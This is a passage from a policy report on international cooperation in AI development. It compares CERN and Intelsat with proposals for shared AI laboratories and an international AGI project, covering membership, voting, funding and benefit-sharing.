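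Older ties explain at least part of this membership, so it can't all be credited to the universal language. Russia, Belarus and Cuba had few prospects of joining an American alliance, and Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia already belonged with China to the BRICS group of emerging economies. Members also gave up little by signing, since nothing reported about the agreement stops them from buying American technology. The benefits are modest so far. A thousand training places a year would not give any member a frontier model, and China's draft export rules of October would let Beijing decide which advanced models its companies could install abroad.

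China's most useful offer to these states may be its companies' AI models. Reiners thinks even Europeans who distrust Beijing could find models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi irresistible, because they are cheap to run and nearly as good as American ones. A government can run them on its own machines, but it would still depend on a Chinese company for the next version.

### Whether middle powers have joined forces

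A third possibility is for countries such as Canada, Germany, Britain and Japan to work together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that a group of them could keep some freedom of choice. At the G7 summit, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, urged democracies to build both the best and the second-best AI, so that China would not be in second place.

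Canada has been the most active organiser. It has put domestic capacity and issue-specific coalitions ahead of a comprehensive AI law, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026). In September its AI minister, Evan Solomon, presented an alliance with Germany at a Canadian technology conference (Hogg, *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*, 2026). Soon afterwards he went to Berlin for further talks on AI sovereignty (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships*, 2026). Canada and the EU were also planning a wider partnership. Tapscott's *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026) reports that Canadian foreign-policy experts wanted the two to adopt a "Middle Power Charter", modelled on Roosevelt and Churchill's 1941 Atlantic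 Charter, at a summit in Montreal.

None of this yet amounts to a coalition with a common budget, shared computers or a joint model. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) still treated coordination as something Britain should help bring about. The smallest countries have an older group, the Forum of Small States, with 108 members. Singapore and Rwanda wrote an AI guide for it in 2024, but the guide does not provide members with computing power.

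Middle powers have good reasons to hesitate over a joint project. Many have joined Pax Silica and do not want to endanger their supply of American chips, which a joint project would also need. Several are paying for national developers that would compete with a shared one. Members would also depend on whichever country hosted the joint model. If it ran in Germany, for example, Canada would be relying on a German government never to do what Washington did in June.

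## CERN and the proposals to copy it for AI

European governments have shared CERN, an expensive particle-physics laboratory in Geneva, for 70 years. Twelve governments founded it, and by 2024 it had 24 member states. People who want several countries to build advanced AI together often cite CERN because its founders promised to serve science in general and no government has since taken it over.

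### How physicists found a subject that governments could share

*An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (Kowarski, 1961) traces the laboratory to two groups that needed each other after the war. Physicists wanted particle accelerators, which had begun to yield discoveries in California but which no single European government seemed willing to pay for, while politicians wanted something European countries could visibly do together. The groups met partly through the United Nations talks on controlling atomic energy, where the Baruch Plan failed. Scientists who attended those talks as experts learned to work with diplomats.

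Kowarski, one of the physicists who planned CERN, describes a dilemma that also faces anyone who wants governments to share AI. Atomic energy made governments willing to spend money but also secretive and protective of their own programmes. The physicists therefore chose high-energy physics, the study of what happens when fast particles collide. It was related closely enough to nuclear fission to benefit national research, but not so closely that governments would insist on secrecy.

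They also asked for little at first. In 1951 a group of experts proposed a temporary organisation, costing at most $250,000, that would design the machines and give its members all the plans. Eleven governments signed up in February 1952, and enough of them had ratified the agreement within three months, which Kowarski attributes to the small sum. When the planners estimated in the spring of 1953 that the project would cost 130 million Swiss francs over seven years, the governments already had designs, staff and a site. Britain was formally an observer throughout this stage, although a British official took a leading part in drafting the permanent treaty.

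### The bargain of 1953

CERN's twelve founders were Belgium, Britain, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, West Germany and Yugoslavia. Their treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960), provides for collaboration "among European States" in research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". It bars work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. Under these terms, European states would control the laboratory and use its machines, and anyone in the world could read its results.

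The duty to publish covered only CERN's own work. A member could withhold any information if it thought sharing it would harm its security. Britain, which had tested its first atomic bomb nine months before the treaty was signed, could join without revealing anything about its weapons. The director and staff could not take instructions from any government.

Each CERN member state had one vote, but contributions depended on national income, and no state had to pay more than 25% of the basic programme. Britain and France each started at 23.84%, West Germany at 17.70% and Italy at 10.20%. The other eight each paid less than 5%. A simple majority could adopt the budget, so seven small states that together paid 19% could outvote the other five.

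The large states risked little by accepting this. Britain's share of the planners' estimate was about 31 million Swiss francs over seven years, after which any member could leave. The members later gave themselves more protection. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971, keeps one vote for each state but requires a two-thirds majority for the budget.

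### Why the United States helped

The United States never joined CERN, but it could have made the project much harder. At a UNESCO meeting in Florence in June 1950, the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed regional research centres, with the State Department's permission. Krige (2004), in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN*, argues that the proposal mattered to Europeans mainly as a sign that Washington would not obstruct a European physics laboratory. The Americans had fewer nuclear secrets to protect after the Soviet bomb test of August 1949.

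Krige, a historian, finds several American motives, the most important of which concerned West Germany. The United States wanted the country to recover as a barrier to communism, but inside European institutions that would limit its independence. The Marshall Plan, which paid for much of Europe's reconstruction, served the same aim. France had just proposed to put coal and steel under shared control for similar reasons. In a joint laboratory, German physicists could return to leading research while other countries monitored them.

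American science also stood to gain. US officials knew that radar, penicillin and the atomic bomb had all depended on discoveries made abroad. They also wanted American physicists to work on the hydrogen bomb, so it helped if Europeans did more of the basic research. Visitors to an open laboratory could also learn informally what foreign scientists, including Soviet ones, were able to do.

Schopper (2005), a former head of CERN, gives the Europeans more of the credit in *Cern's Early History Revisited*. He points out that European physicists and politicians had proposed a joint laboratory before Rabi spoke, and that Rabi "bowed out" once the resolution passed. The two accounts are compatible, since Europeans devised the project and the strongest outside power saw reasons to welcome it. A joint European AI laboratory could not count on the same welcome, because if it succeeded it would compete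 with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whereas CERN took no customers from American companies.

### Whether the purpose or the subject held it together

CERN had a civilian purpose and a subject of little commercial or military value, so its success alone does not show which of these attracted its members. However, the founders also considered a civilian laboratory with a different subject. Many Europeans hoped that it would have a nuclear reactor as well as an accelerator.

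Rabi insisted that a reactor would wreck the project. Reactors were too closely tied to atomic power, and each government would have put its own industry, or its private dealings with Washington, ahead of the common effort. Allied law also banned reactor construction in Germany. Krige (2005) explains in *CERN's Early History Revisited* that the French plan for a reactor would have excluded the country the Americans most wanted to include.

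Euratom is a rough test of Rabi's prediction. Five of CERN's members founded it with Luxembourg in 1957 to develop civilian nuclear power. But several of them were building their own reactor industries, and by the late 1960s the members could not agree on a long-term research programme. Euratom differed from CERN in other ways, including being one of the new European Communities, but its troubles suggest that a peaceful purpose is not enough to keep members cooperating when they expect to compete over the results.

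CERN's civilian purpose still helped it attract members. Neutral Sweden and Switzerland, and communist Yugoslavia, would probably not have joined Britain and France in a weapons laboratory. Because CERN had to publish its results, Greece, which paid less than 1% of the budget, could also read the same papers as France. But publication was easy to promise because nobody could build a weapon or a profitable product from the results.

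The promise to serve science did not attract everyone either. The organisers invited all of UNESCO's European members to the founding conference in 1951, but the Eastern European countries did not reply. The Soviet Union and its allies later set up their own institute, modelled on CERN, at Dubna, near Moscow. *American Hegemony and the Postwar Reconstruction of Science in Europe*, a Physics Today review of a book by Krige, describes CERN as partly an attempt to make European science "apolitical, liberal, and decidedly Western-leaning".

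Frontier AI resembles the reactor more than the accelerator, because governments and companies expect it to bring them money and military strength. An international AI laboratory could do as the physicists did and choose a less sensitive related subject, studying only how to make models reliable. But a method that makes a model more reliable usually makes it more useful too, so members might soon want to keep the results to themselves.

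### The break with Russia

CERN first made a formal agreement with Soviet scientists in 1967, and cooperation lasted through the rest of the Cold War. In March 2022, CERN suspended Russia's observer status in response to the invasion of Ukraine two weeks earlier. As the war continued, its governing council decided in December 2023 to let its agreements with Russia and Belarus expire the following year (CERN 2023). The agreement with Russia ended on 30 November 2024.

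About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before Russia invaded Ukraine, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). About 90 found jobs with institutes elsewhere and could stay. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs and 50 million francs' worth of promised equipment and other contributions.

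The council kept one link, CERN's separate agreement with the institute at Dubna, which is formally an international organisation with 16 member countries. The agreement remained in force only for existing projects and people. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works at CERN, objected that nearly 80% of Dubna's budget and 93% of its employees came from Russia, and that the institute worked with Russian institutes under sanctions for supporting the military. Hannes Jung, a German physicist, wanted to keep a channel open for the future. Others worried that young Russian physicists with no access to CERN would turn to military work.

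Russia was easier to remove because it had never been a member. Under the Convention, two-thirds of the members can expel a state that fails to meet its obligations to CERN, but the listed obligations do not include refraining from invading another country. A full member of a laboratory is therefore better protected from removal than a state that only cooperates with it.

Russia also lost less by being excluded from CERN than a state would lose by being excluded from an AI laboratory. Physicists in Moscow lost their place in the work, but they can still learn the results from CERN's papers. The main benefit of an AI laboratory would be the use of its models, which its members could withdraw from a country overnight.

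### What people want to copy

According to GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly suggested a CERN for AI at a conference there in 2017. People have since used the phrase for so many plans that it has little fixed meaning. In a student project on AI governance, Wright found it unclear whether some proposals aimed to make AI safer or more capable, and warned that the comparison could make people think they already knew how to run such an organisation.

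Two of the most detailed plans have very different beneficiaries. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a laboratory to strengthen Europe and its closest partners. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, proposes a single civilian project in the interest of the whole world.

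| | CERN in 1953 | The European plan | Brundage's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared beneficiary | European science, with results open to all | Europe and trusted partners | All of humanity |
| Members | Twelve European states | EU and associated states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | The US and its allies at first, and eventually every country |
| Votes | One for each state | Partly weighted by investment | Undecided, but with wide approval for major decisions |
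| Security | No secret work | A closed tier for sensitive research | The highest available protection for models |
| Companies | No formal role | Investors, customers and advisers | Partners that pool computers, staff and methods |
| Benefits | Published results | Open models, licences and perhaps dividends | Access to models, and solutions to shared problems |

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes another possible beneficiary, a group of "bridge powers" caught between the United States and China. It cites both CERN and Airbus as precedents. Airbus may be the better comparison, because its European partners built a product to sell and had to divide the factories and profits among themselves.

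### A laboratory for Europe and its partners

The European plan would admit full and partial members, but only full members could vote and use the most sensitive research. Full membership might depend on respect for democracy and the rule of law. Petropoulos and colleagues want Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders for their researchers and money, and to show from the start that countries outside the EU can join. The members could suspend or expel a state that leaked technology or obstructed the work, a matter that CERN's 1953 Convention left unsettled.

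Voting at the laboratory would depend partly on how much each country paid, unlike at CERN. The laboratory's higher cost helps explain the difference. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that it would need €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. A country that paid a quarter of the lower figure would contribute €7.5 billion, and its parliament would be unlikely to let a group of much smaller contributors decide how to spend it.

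Companies could invest, fund particular programmes in return for some of the intellectual property, and advise the governing board, but only governments would have votes on it. Members would share the profits. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, suggest a shareholder system that would pay members dividends from commercial models.

People outside the membership would benefit less as the technology improved. At first the laboratory would release its models for anyone to download. It would license more dangerous ones to approved companies, and it would run the most dangerous ones itself and sell access. This is a sensible response to the risk of misuse, but it means outsiders would have the freest access to the least important models.

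Slow decisions are an obvious danger. CERN's treaty came into force more than four years after Rabi's speech, and an AI laboratory that took as long would start with an obsolete plan. Petropoulos and colleagues would avoid a treaty by setting up a "joint undertaking", a kind of public-private partnership that already exists in EU law. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that buys Europe's supercomputers, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it. Under their proposal, national representatives would decide only strategy, and programme directors would control their own projects.

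EuroHPC launched quickly but then struggled to recruit specialists, and EU auditors found that it had only 36 staff in 2023. An AI laboratory would have to compete for researchers with companies that pay far more. A joint undertaking might also reassure Canada less than a treaty would, because EU institutions could change the law that created the undertaking.

The plan's estimate of what the laboratory would need to catch up now looks too low. Reddel and Pataki thought about 200,000 of Nvidia's best chips would let it compete with the leading companies by 2026. In March 2026, OpenAI raised more than three times the laboratory's three-year budget in a single funding round.

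### What Europe has adopted

Commission president Ursula von der Leyen made the European version of the idea official policy in July 2024 by including it in her programme for a second term, as the Centre for Future Generations' *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024) describes. By late 2026 the Commission had adopted parts of it but had not created a single laboratory on the scale the think tank wanted.

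The main result is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which helps scientists in fields outside AI use it. In October 2026 it opened a website where researchers can find data, computing power and expertise, according to EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026). The Commission also began collecting pledges of models, computing power and training from companies and foundations. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind among the first contributors, which had to show support for science beyond their commercial interests.

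Breizh-Info's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) puts RAISE's initial funding at €107 million, rising to more than €3 billion a year by 2028. The larger figure matches the Commission's target for all AI research in its main science programme, so RAISE itself may receive much less. The Centre for Future Generations had hoped that RAISE would become the research centre of a CERN for AI. So far it is closer to the earlier proposals that Reddel and Pataki criticised for focusing on the use of AI in science.

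The Commission is handling computing power separately. In July 2026 it invited bids to build the seven planned gigafactories (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). European countries have also agreed to set up the European Future AI Lab, a joint laboratory for frontier models. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a public-private venture with more than €1 billion in initial funding, due to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

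The European Future AI Lab is the closest governments have come to a CERN for AI, but it will start with about a thirtieth of the money in the think tank's plan. CERN also started small, and its members spent more once it had produced results. But CERN's planners could design one of the most powerful machines in the world for 130 million francs, while the new lab will have to catch up with competitors that are already far ahead.

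The new laboratory is meant to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. CERN's founders also wanted to keep up with the United States, but they promised their results to everyone. The European projects of 2026 copy CERN's cost-sharing more than its aim of serving everyone.

### A laboratory for everyone

Brundage bases his plan on the argument, also made by Bostrom and colleagues, that everyone who bears the risks of very advanced AI deserves some of the benefits. Companies and countries would first work together on secure chips and data centres, then on safety research. They would jointly build AI well beyond human ability only after these steps, and then distribute versions of it around the world.

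The United States would ideally lead from the start, joined by its closest intelligence allies, the countries that make chips and chip-making machines, and the EU. Brundage thinks China would need to join soon afterward, given its strength in AI and the importance of Taiwan's chip factories. He hopes an open and competent first stage would allow both the United States and China to take part, but he does not claim to have solved the problem of distrust between them.

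Governments and companies would join in small steps. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3%. Members could also make promises that took effect only once enough others had made them. CERN's founders also started small, with a cheap planning body. Brundage expects companies to join partly to protect themselves, since a government that thought the industry reckless might otherwise regulate it out of existence or nationalize it.

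The risk of theft is a serious objection to this plan, because a laboratory with staff from many countries would give many intelligence services a way in. Even the far more secretive Manhattan Project failed to keep Soviet spies out. CERN offers no guidance, because it had nothing to steal. In response, Brundage proposes that members not pool their best methods until the models are secure against theft by even the most capable states, and that each researcher know only part of how the system works, so that one spy could not take everything.

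These precautions would make the project harder to trust. If Indian scientists could see only one component, their government would have to rely on others' assurances about the rest. Brundage also suggests that the US National Security Agency could test the laboratory's defences, but recognises that this might make the project look like an arm of American intelligence. He would rely on whistleblower protection and openness about everything except the models and the most sensitive methods. He admits that outsiders may be unable to trust a project that divides up knowledge in this way.

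Brundage wants control of the AI not to depend on where it runs. Governments and the public would help set the rules for the AI's behaviour and the level of risk the project could take, and randomly chosen citizens might make some decisions. He mentions CERN as evidence that many parties can control a shared facility. But Switzerland could not have used CERN's accelerators to dominate its neighbours, whereas the United States could gain enormous power by seizing an AI project on its territory.

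Military uses are among the parts of his plan Brundage is least sure about. His project is civilian, but its members would still have armies that wanted the best AI. He considers arms-control agreements outside the project, or letting the project develop defensive technology and share it widely. Either would be a large departure from CERN, whose members could leave weapons out of its work.

He has also left open how companies would make money from what they built together. The answer could decide whether they joined, since OpenAI and Anthropic have investors who expect a return. Everyone else would receive direct access to some models, weaker versions to run themselves, and solutions to problems such as disease.

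### Rivals that carry on

A joint project would not stop anyone else from building frontier AI. Brundage argues that a large enough coalition would still outpace its rivals, because it would combine computing power and methods that companies now keep from one another. If China were excluded, it might match the coalition's chips but would have fewer researchers to draw on. Members would use intelligence agencies and records of chip sales to watch for secret projects. With a comfortable lead, they could slow down when a safety problem arose.

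Brundage concedes that the strength of outside projects would limit how long the members could wait. If Chinese models are only months behind American ones, a coalition without China would start with little time to wait. Its lead would grow only if pooling sped up the work, and large international organisations are often slow. Brundage accepts that the project could become an ineffective bureaucracy and wants its founders to plan in advance how to close it down.

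The European plan would add a new laboratory to the race, whereas Brundage's project would merge existing teams. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a team usually makes the race more dangerous. Supporters of the plan could answer that the laboratory would specialise in trustworthy AI and set an example for others. That would help only if its models were good enough for customers to choose them, or its safety methods were cheap enough for competitors to copy.

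Some critics compare Brundage's plan to the Baruch Plan. He accepts the comparison and thinks his plan might fail for similar reasons, but he sees two advantages. First, companies developed AI, so governments do not yet have to give up a weapon of their own. Second, very few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that print them, so members could keep chips from a rival project, though China is trying hard to build its own supply chain.

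### Whether inspectors should come first

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has called for a "CERN for AGI", where researchers from many countries would work together on the last steps towards AGI and on making it safe. His proposal is the closest in spirit to the original CERN because it concentrates on research. He has said much less than Brundage about who would join, how companies would take part or who would own the results. He has also called for an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

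Some AI safety campaigners would prioritise inspection and regard a joint laboratory as a distraction. They argue that the main obstacle to safety is a lack of enforcement rather than research. In their view, the laboratory governments are most likely to build would trail the leading companies and restrain nobody, while one that merged those companies is politically infeasible. They want governments to agree a treaty on limits that no developer may cross, then create an agency to verify compliance. Governments followed a similar order to protect the ozone layer, signing a general agreement in 1985 and adding detailed, increasingly strict controls afterwards.

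One reply is that inspection alone gives most countries little reason to sign. A treaty that only forbids things would require India or Brazil to give up options for nothing, whereas a laboratory could offer its members models and a vote. Under the nuclear system that the IAEA polices, states that renounced the bomb were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology in return.

The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a proposal that combines features of the two institutions. Countries could accumulate large amounts of computing power only if they accepted verifiable safety rules. One international facility would train all frontier models and share them under inspectors' supervision. The inspectors would have a single site to watch, and the facility would have fewer rivals. But the arrangement depends on controlling the supply of chips,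 so the United States and its chip-making allies would have to enforce it, and China would have to accept their power to do so.

The case for starting with inspectors is strongest against the European plan, which is meant to make Europe more competitive and would not slow anyone else. It is weaker against Brundage's plan, because the safety work and secure data centres in its early stages would also help inspectors. Starting with inspectors would still involve the hardest negotiation, since a treaty on limits needs the United States and China as much as a joint laboratory does. Each would have to let foreigners examine its most valuable technology without gaining a share in the other's.

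## Intelsat and shared ownership as a way to hold a coalition together

Unlike CERN's research, which nobody could sell, satellite communications promised large profits and had obvious military uses. The United States nevertheless put them under an international organisation in 1964, later known as Intelsat, which was meant to benefit "all nations of the world". Governments that joined owned part of the satellites, voted on how to run them and earned a return on their money. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), recommend Intelsat as a model for an international AGI project because they expect people to use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

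### Why the United States shared what it could have built alone

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union sent the first person into space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice-President Lyndon Johnson's report recommended a moon landing and a global system of communications satellites. The satellites offered a quicker victory because the United States already led in that technology.

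AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, was ready to build a satellite system without foreign partners and had told regulators in 1960 that it wanted its own network. But most of its traffic ran between America and Europe, so it had little commercial reason to serve Africa or Asia. It also planned to use satellites at medium altitude, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations.

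The government wanted to reach developing countries, keep them from turning communist, spread American culture there and draw them away from their former colonial rulers. It therefore preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. The aim of serving the whole world thus influenced the technology. The armed forces also wanted geostationary satellites, because troops might be able to carry the ground stations with them.

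The Defense Department preferred that a private company own the system, while the State and Justice Departments wanted public ownership. Congress compromised in August 1962 by creating the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT). Telephone and telegraph companies would hold half of its shares and the general public the other half, and the president would appoint three of its 15 directors. COMSAT (1978) dates the company's formation to 1 February 1963 and describes its task as setting up a global commercial system with organisations from other countries. In June 1964 COMSAT raised $200 million from investors, the expected cost of the whole system.

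### The interim agreements of 1964

Within a month of the 1962 act, American officials had decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations. They expected both to demand one vote per country, and they feared the Soviet Union would use the UN to cause delays. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and bargained as a group instead. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia to counterbalance them.

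Negotiators finished the treaty in August 1964. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave each member a quota that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The negotiators based quotas on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States had 61% and would pay $122 million of the estimated $200 million cost. Britain would pay $16.8 million for its 8.4%, and Japan $4 million for its 2%.

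Members could use inventions from the jointly funded work royalty-free in the satellite system. Intelsat awarded contracts to the best bidder, but when bids were equally good, it tried to spread the work among members in proportion to their quotas. Countries that did not invest could still use the satellites.

COMSAT cast the American votes and also managed the system, so it was largely supervising itself. The members' committee had to approve any contract worth more than $500,000, which gave the other governments some protection.

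### Counting the votes

The United States held 61% of the votes, so it could win an ordinary vote alone. The 15 European members together held 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%. On 14 important matters, the votes in favour had to exceed the American share by at least 12.5 points, so a proposal needed 73.5%.

| Decision | Votes needed | Smallest group that could approve it |
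|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | A majority of votes cast | The United States |
| Fourteen important matters | 73.5% | The United States and members with another 12.5% |
| Some of those matters after 60 days | 69.5% | The United States and members with another 8.5% |

No important proposal could pass without the United States, because all the other members together had only 39% of the vote. But the United States also needed European votes. With Canada, Australia and Japan it reached 69.5%, four points short of the threshold, and Britain, France or West Germany could each have made up the difference.

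After 60 days without a decision, the margin fell to 8.5 points on the choice of satellites for the first global system and on certain budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that many votes, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. On other important matters, such as the prices users paid, a united Europe could still prevent a decision.

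New members could take up to 17% of the votes, which would reduce every founder's share proportionally. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 50.6% (61 × 0.83). Forethought gives a starting share of 60.1% and a minimum of 50.5%, but the treaty lists a starting share of 61%.

Newcomers also weakened Europe's position. Once they held about 4.4% of the votes, the United States could in principle have reached the full 12.5-point margin with their votes and those of its three non-European partners. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

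### How American control declined

European governments accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The treaty required the United States to call a conference on permanent arrangements, and everyone expected America's technological lead to have shrunk by then. American negotiators knowingly gave up some later influence in exchange for speed and early control. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

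Negotiations on the permanent treaty began in February 1969, and it took effect in February 1973. *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) commits the organisation to serving "all mankind". Every member state had one vote in an assembly, but the assembly mostly made recommendations. A board of about 20 governors ran the organisation, and their votes still depended on use of the satellite system.

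No governor could cast more than 40% of the board's votes. The board could approve a major decision with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, however few votes they held. Even with 40% of the votes, the United States could no longer block a decision without three other governors on its side. COMSAT's contract to manage the system ended in 1979.

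To carry out the promise to serve everyone, the treaty also required Intelsat to charge all customers the same rate for the same type of service, so Chad paid no more than the United States. No leading AI laboratory's mission includes a commitment that specific.

Shared ownership gave members a reason to stay, but for years they also had few alternatives. A 1965 White House directive barred the launch of non-Intelsat communications satellites from the United States, and Europe's Ariane rocket did not fly until 1979. The Soviet Union proposed a rival, Intersputnik, in 1968 and established it in 1971. Intersputnik's *Establishment Agreement* calls it an "open international organization", but it remained tiny. Both organisations were open to all countries, so openness cannot explain why Intelsat was so much larger. Intelsat had better technology and had started years earlier.

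From the 1970s Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellites, then from regional systems and undersea fibre-optic cables. It had to cut prices in rich countries, and its equal-pricing rule extended those cuts to poor countries, which would otherwise have paid far more. Rich members became less willing to support this arrangement. The end of the Cold War also gave America much less reason to win over developing countries, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Its service to poorer countries had depended on a powerful member having its own reasons to support that service.

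### A treaty for an AGI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* applies this model to AI in unusual detail. MacAskill published it in January 2026 as unfinished work and endorsed the idea only tentatively. He had become more hesitant since first writing it, partly because he now thought ordinary commercial incentives were more likely to make AI safe.

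The project would develop advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity". It would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its permission. The aim is a temporary monopoly that would let the developers slow down at dangerous moments without losing their lead.

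| Group | Share of the equity | How it would get its share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | By investing |
| Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany | 15% in total | By investing |
| States "in good standing" | 10% in total | By not training frontier models without permission and not attacking members |
| Other governments, companies and individuals | 23% in total | By buying shares in stages |

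The first four of the smaller founders already share intelligence with the United States, and the other four are important to chipmaking. MacAskill admits that this group is unrepresentative and unfair to most of the world, but thinks the United States would not accept a broader one.

The United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values it should have, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The second condition matters because the United States might reach two-thirds of the votes by itself. Companies and individuals could own shares but not vote, so if they bought the full 23%, the United States would hold at least 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. The draft treaty at the end of the proposal includes only the requirement for two-thirds of the votes, so it could give the United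 States control of every major decision.

MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder would have a switch that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, and no one could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. He concedes that the United States might reject the switches. A milder version would let each founder destroy only its own chips.

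### What 0.18% would buy

The 10% reserve is the project's main financial offer to countries outside it. Half would go to states in equal shares and half according to population. Suppose that 150 states with 7 billion people qualify. A state of 200 million, slightly smaller than Brazil, would receive:

5% ÷ 150 + 5% × (200 million ÷ 7 billion) = 0.033% + 0.143% ≈ 0.18%

If the project made $1 trillion a year in profit and paid it all out, this state would receive about $1.8 billion, or nearly $9 per person. Even at $10 trillion, that would be only about $88 per person. The United States would own about 170 times as much per person, though it would have paid for its stake.

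This would probably lead to very little restraint. In the earlier example of a rival deciding whether to race, a share of 0.18% could change the decision only if the rival's chance of winning was between about 3% and 5%. Most states could not build a frontier model anyway, and a state with a serious programme would give up far more than it received.

The rest of the offer is more persuasive. States in good standing could buy access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products and receive a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would exclude other states from all AI-related trade. For a country whose hospitals and factories ran on AI, the threat of exclusion would matter much more than $9 per person.

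But recipients would have little protection. The project's members would decide whether a state was in good standing, and non-members would have no vote. A government could stop its own research, come to depend on the project's models and then lose access to them in a dispute over whether it had broken the rules.

### Sharing money, access or technology

MacAskill mostly offers outsiders money and access. Dennis and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, add a third option, sharing the resources that developers use to build AI.

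| What a project could share | Examples | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Cash payments, a global fund, shares in AI companies | Shareholders or taxpayers refuse to pay, or officials misuse the money |
| Access | Cheap subscriptions, use of models over the internet, downloadable models | Criminals misuse the models, or people lack the infrastructure to use them |
| Resources | Chips, computing time, data, training methods, skilled staff | Recipients build dangerous systems or join the race |

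Money is the most flexible of these, because a government can spend it on vaccines or roads as easily as on AI. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have companies promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Companies might agree while such profits seemed remote, then resist when the payments came due. Governments also have a poor record of keeping such promises. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of just 0.7% of national income. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. These funds would give donors an established channel but would not make them contribute.

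Access is easier to provide because companies already want customers. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) distinguish benefits that spread through markets from those that someone deliberately shares. Markets reach some people much sooner than others. In January 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month worldwide, so a year's subscription was at least a fifth of average annual income in the poorest countries. The cost of using AI has fallen quickly, but that doesn't help the third or so of the world's people who lack reliable internet access.

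Governments also have to decide where a shared model would run. Belfield describes two options for a US-led partnership. Users in member states could reach a central model over the internet, or the partnership could transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each state. Local copies would be harder to withdraw, but each one would be another target for theft.

Sharing technology would do the most to make recipients independent, but it also carries the greatest risk of making a race worse. If a leading state shares its methods with one that is behind, the gap narrows, and the second state may decide to compete when it would otherwise have stayed out. Sharing the same methods could reassure a country that had no intention of racing.

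Sharing can work even between rivals when it reduces a danger to both. The United States gives China data on the positions of objects in orbit to help prevent satellite collisions. AI tools for detecting epidemics or defending computer networks might be shared in the same way, as long as recipients could not easily turn them into weapons. Neither side has to trust the other with its most powerful technology for this kind of sharing to work.

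### Where the comparison with satellites breaks down

Intelsat could separate civilian from military work. Its permanent treaty barred specialised military services and exempted satellites used only for national security, so armed forces could run their own systems. An AGI project would find this separation much harder because the same model could do both kinds of work. The project would lose its monopoly if each member could keep a military version, but if none could, the United States would have to trust its allies with one of its most important weapons.

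Forethought suggests admitting only close intelligence partners, or giving founders full access to the technology and other members less. Either would make the project easier to run, but most countries would be in much the same position as customers of an American company, except that they would also receive some of the profits.

Intelsat went from an American law to a signed treaty in two years, far less time than CERN's founders needed, because few governments took part and they postponed the hardest questions. Two years could still be too long for AI. An AGI project would also need the cooperation of existing companies and their investors, whereas Congress created COMSAT as a new company.

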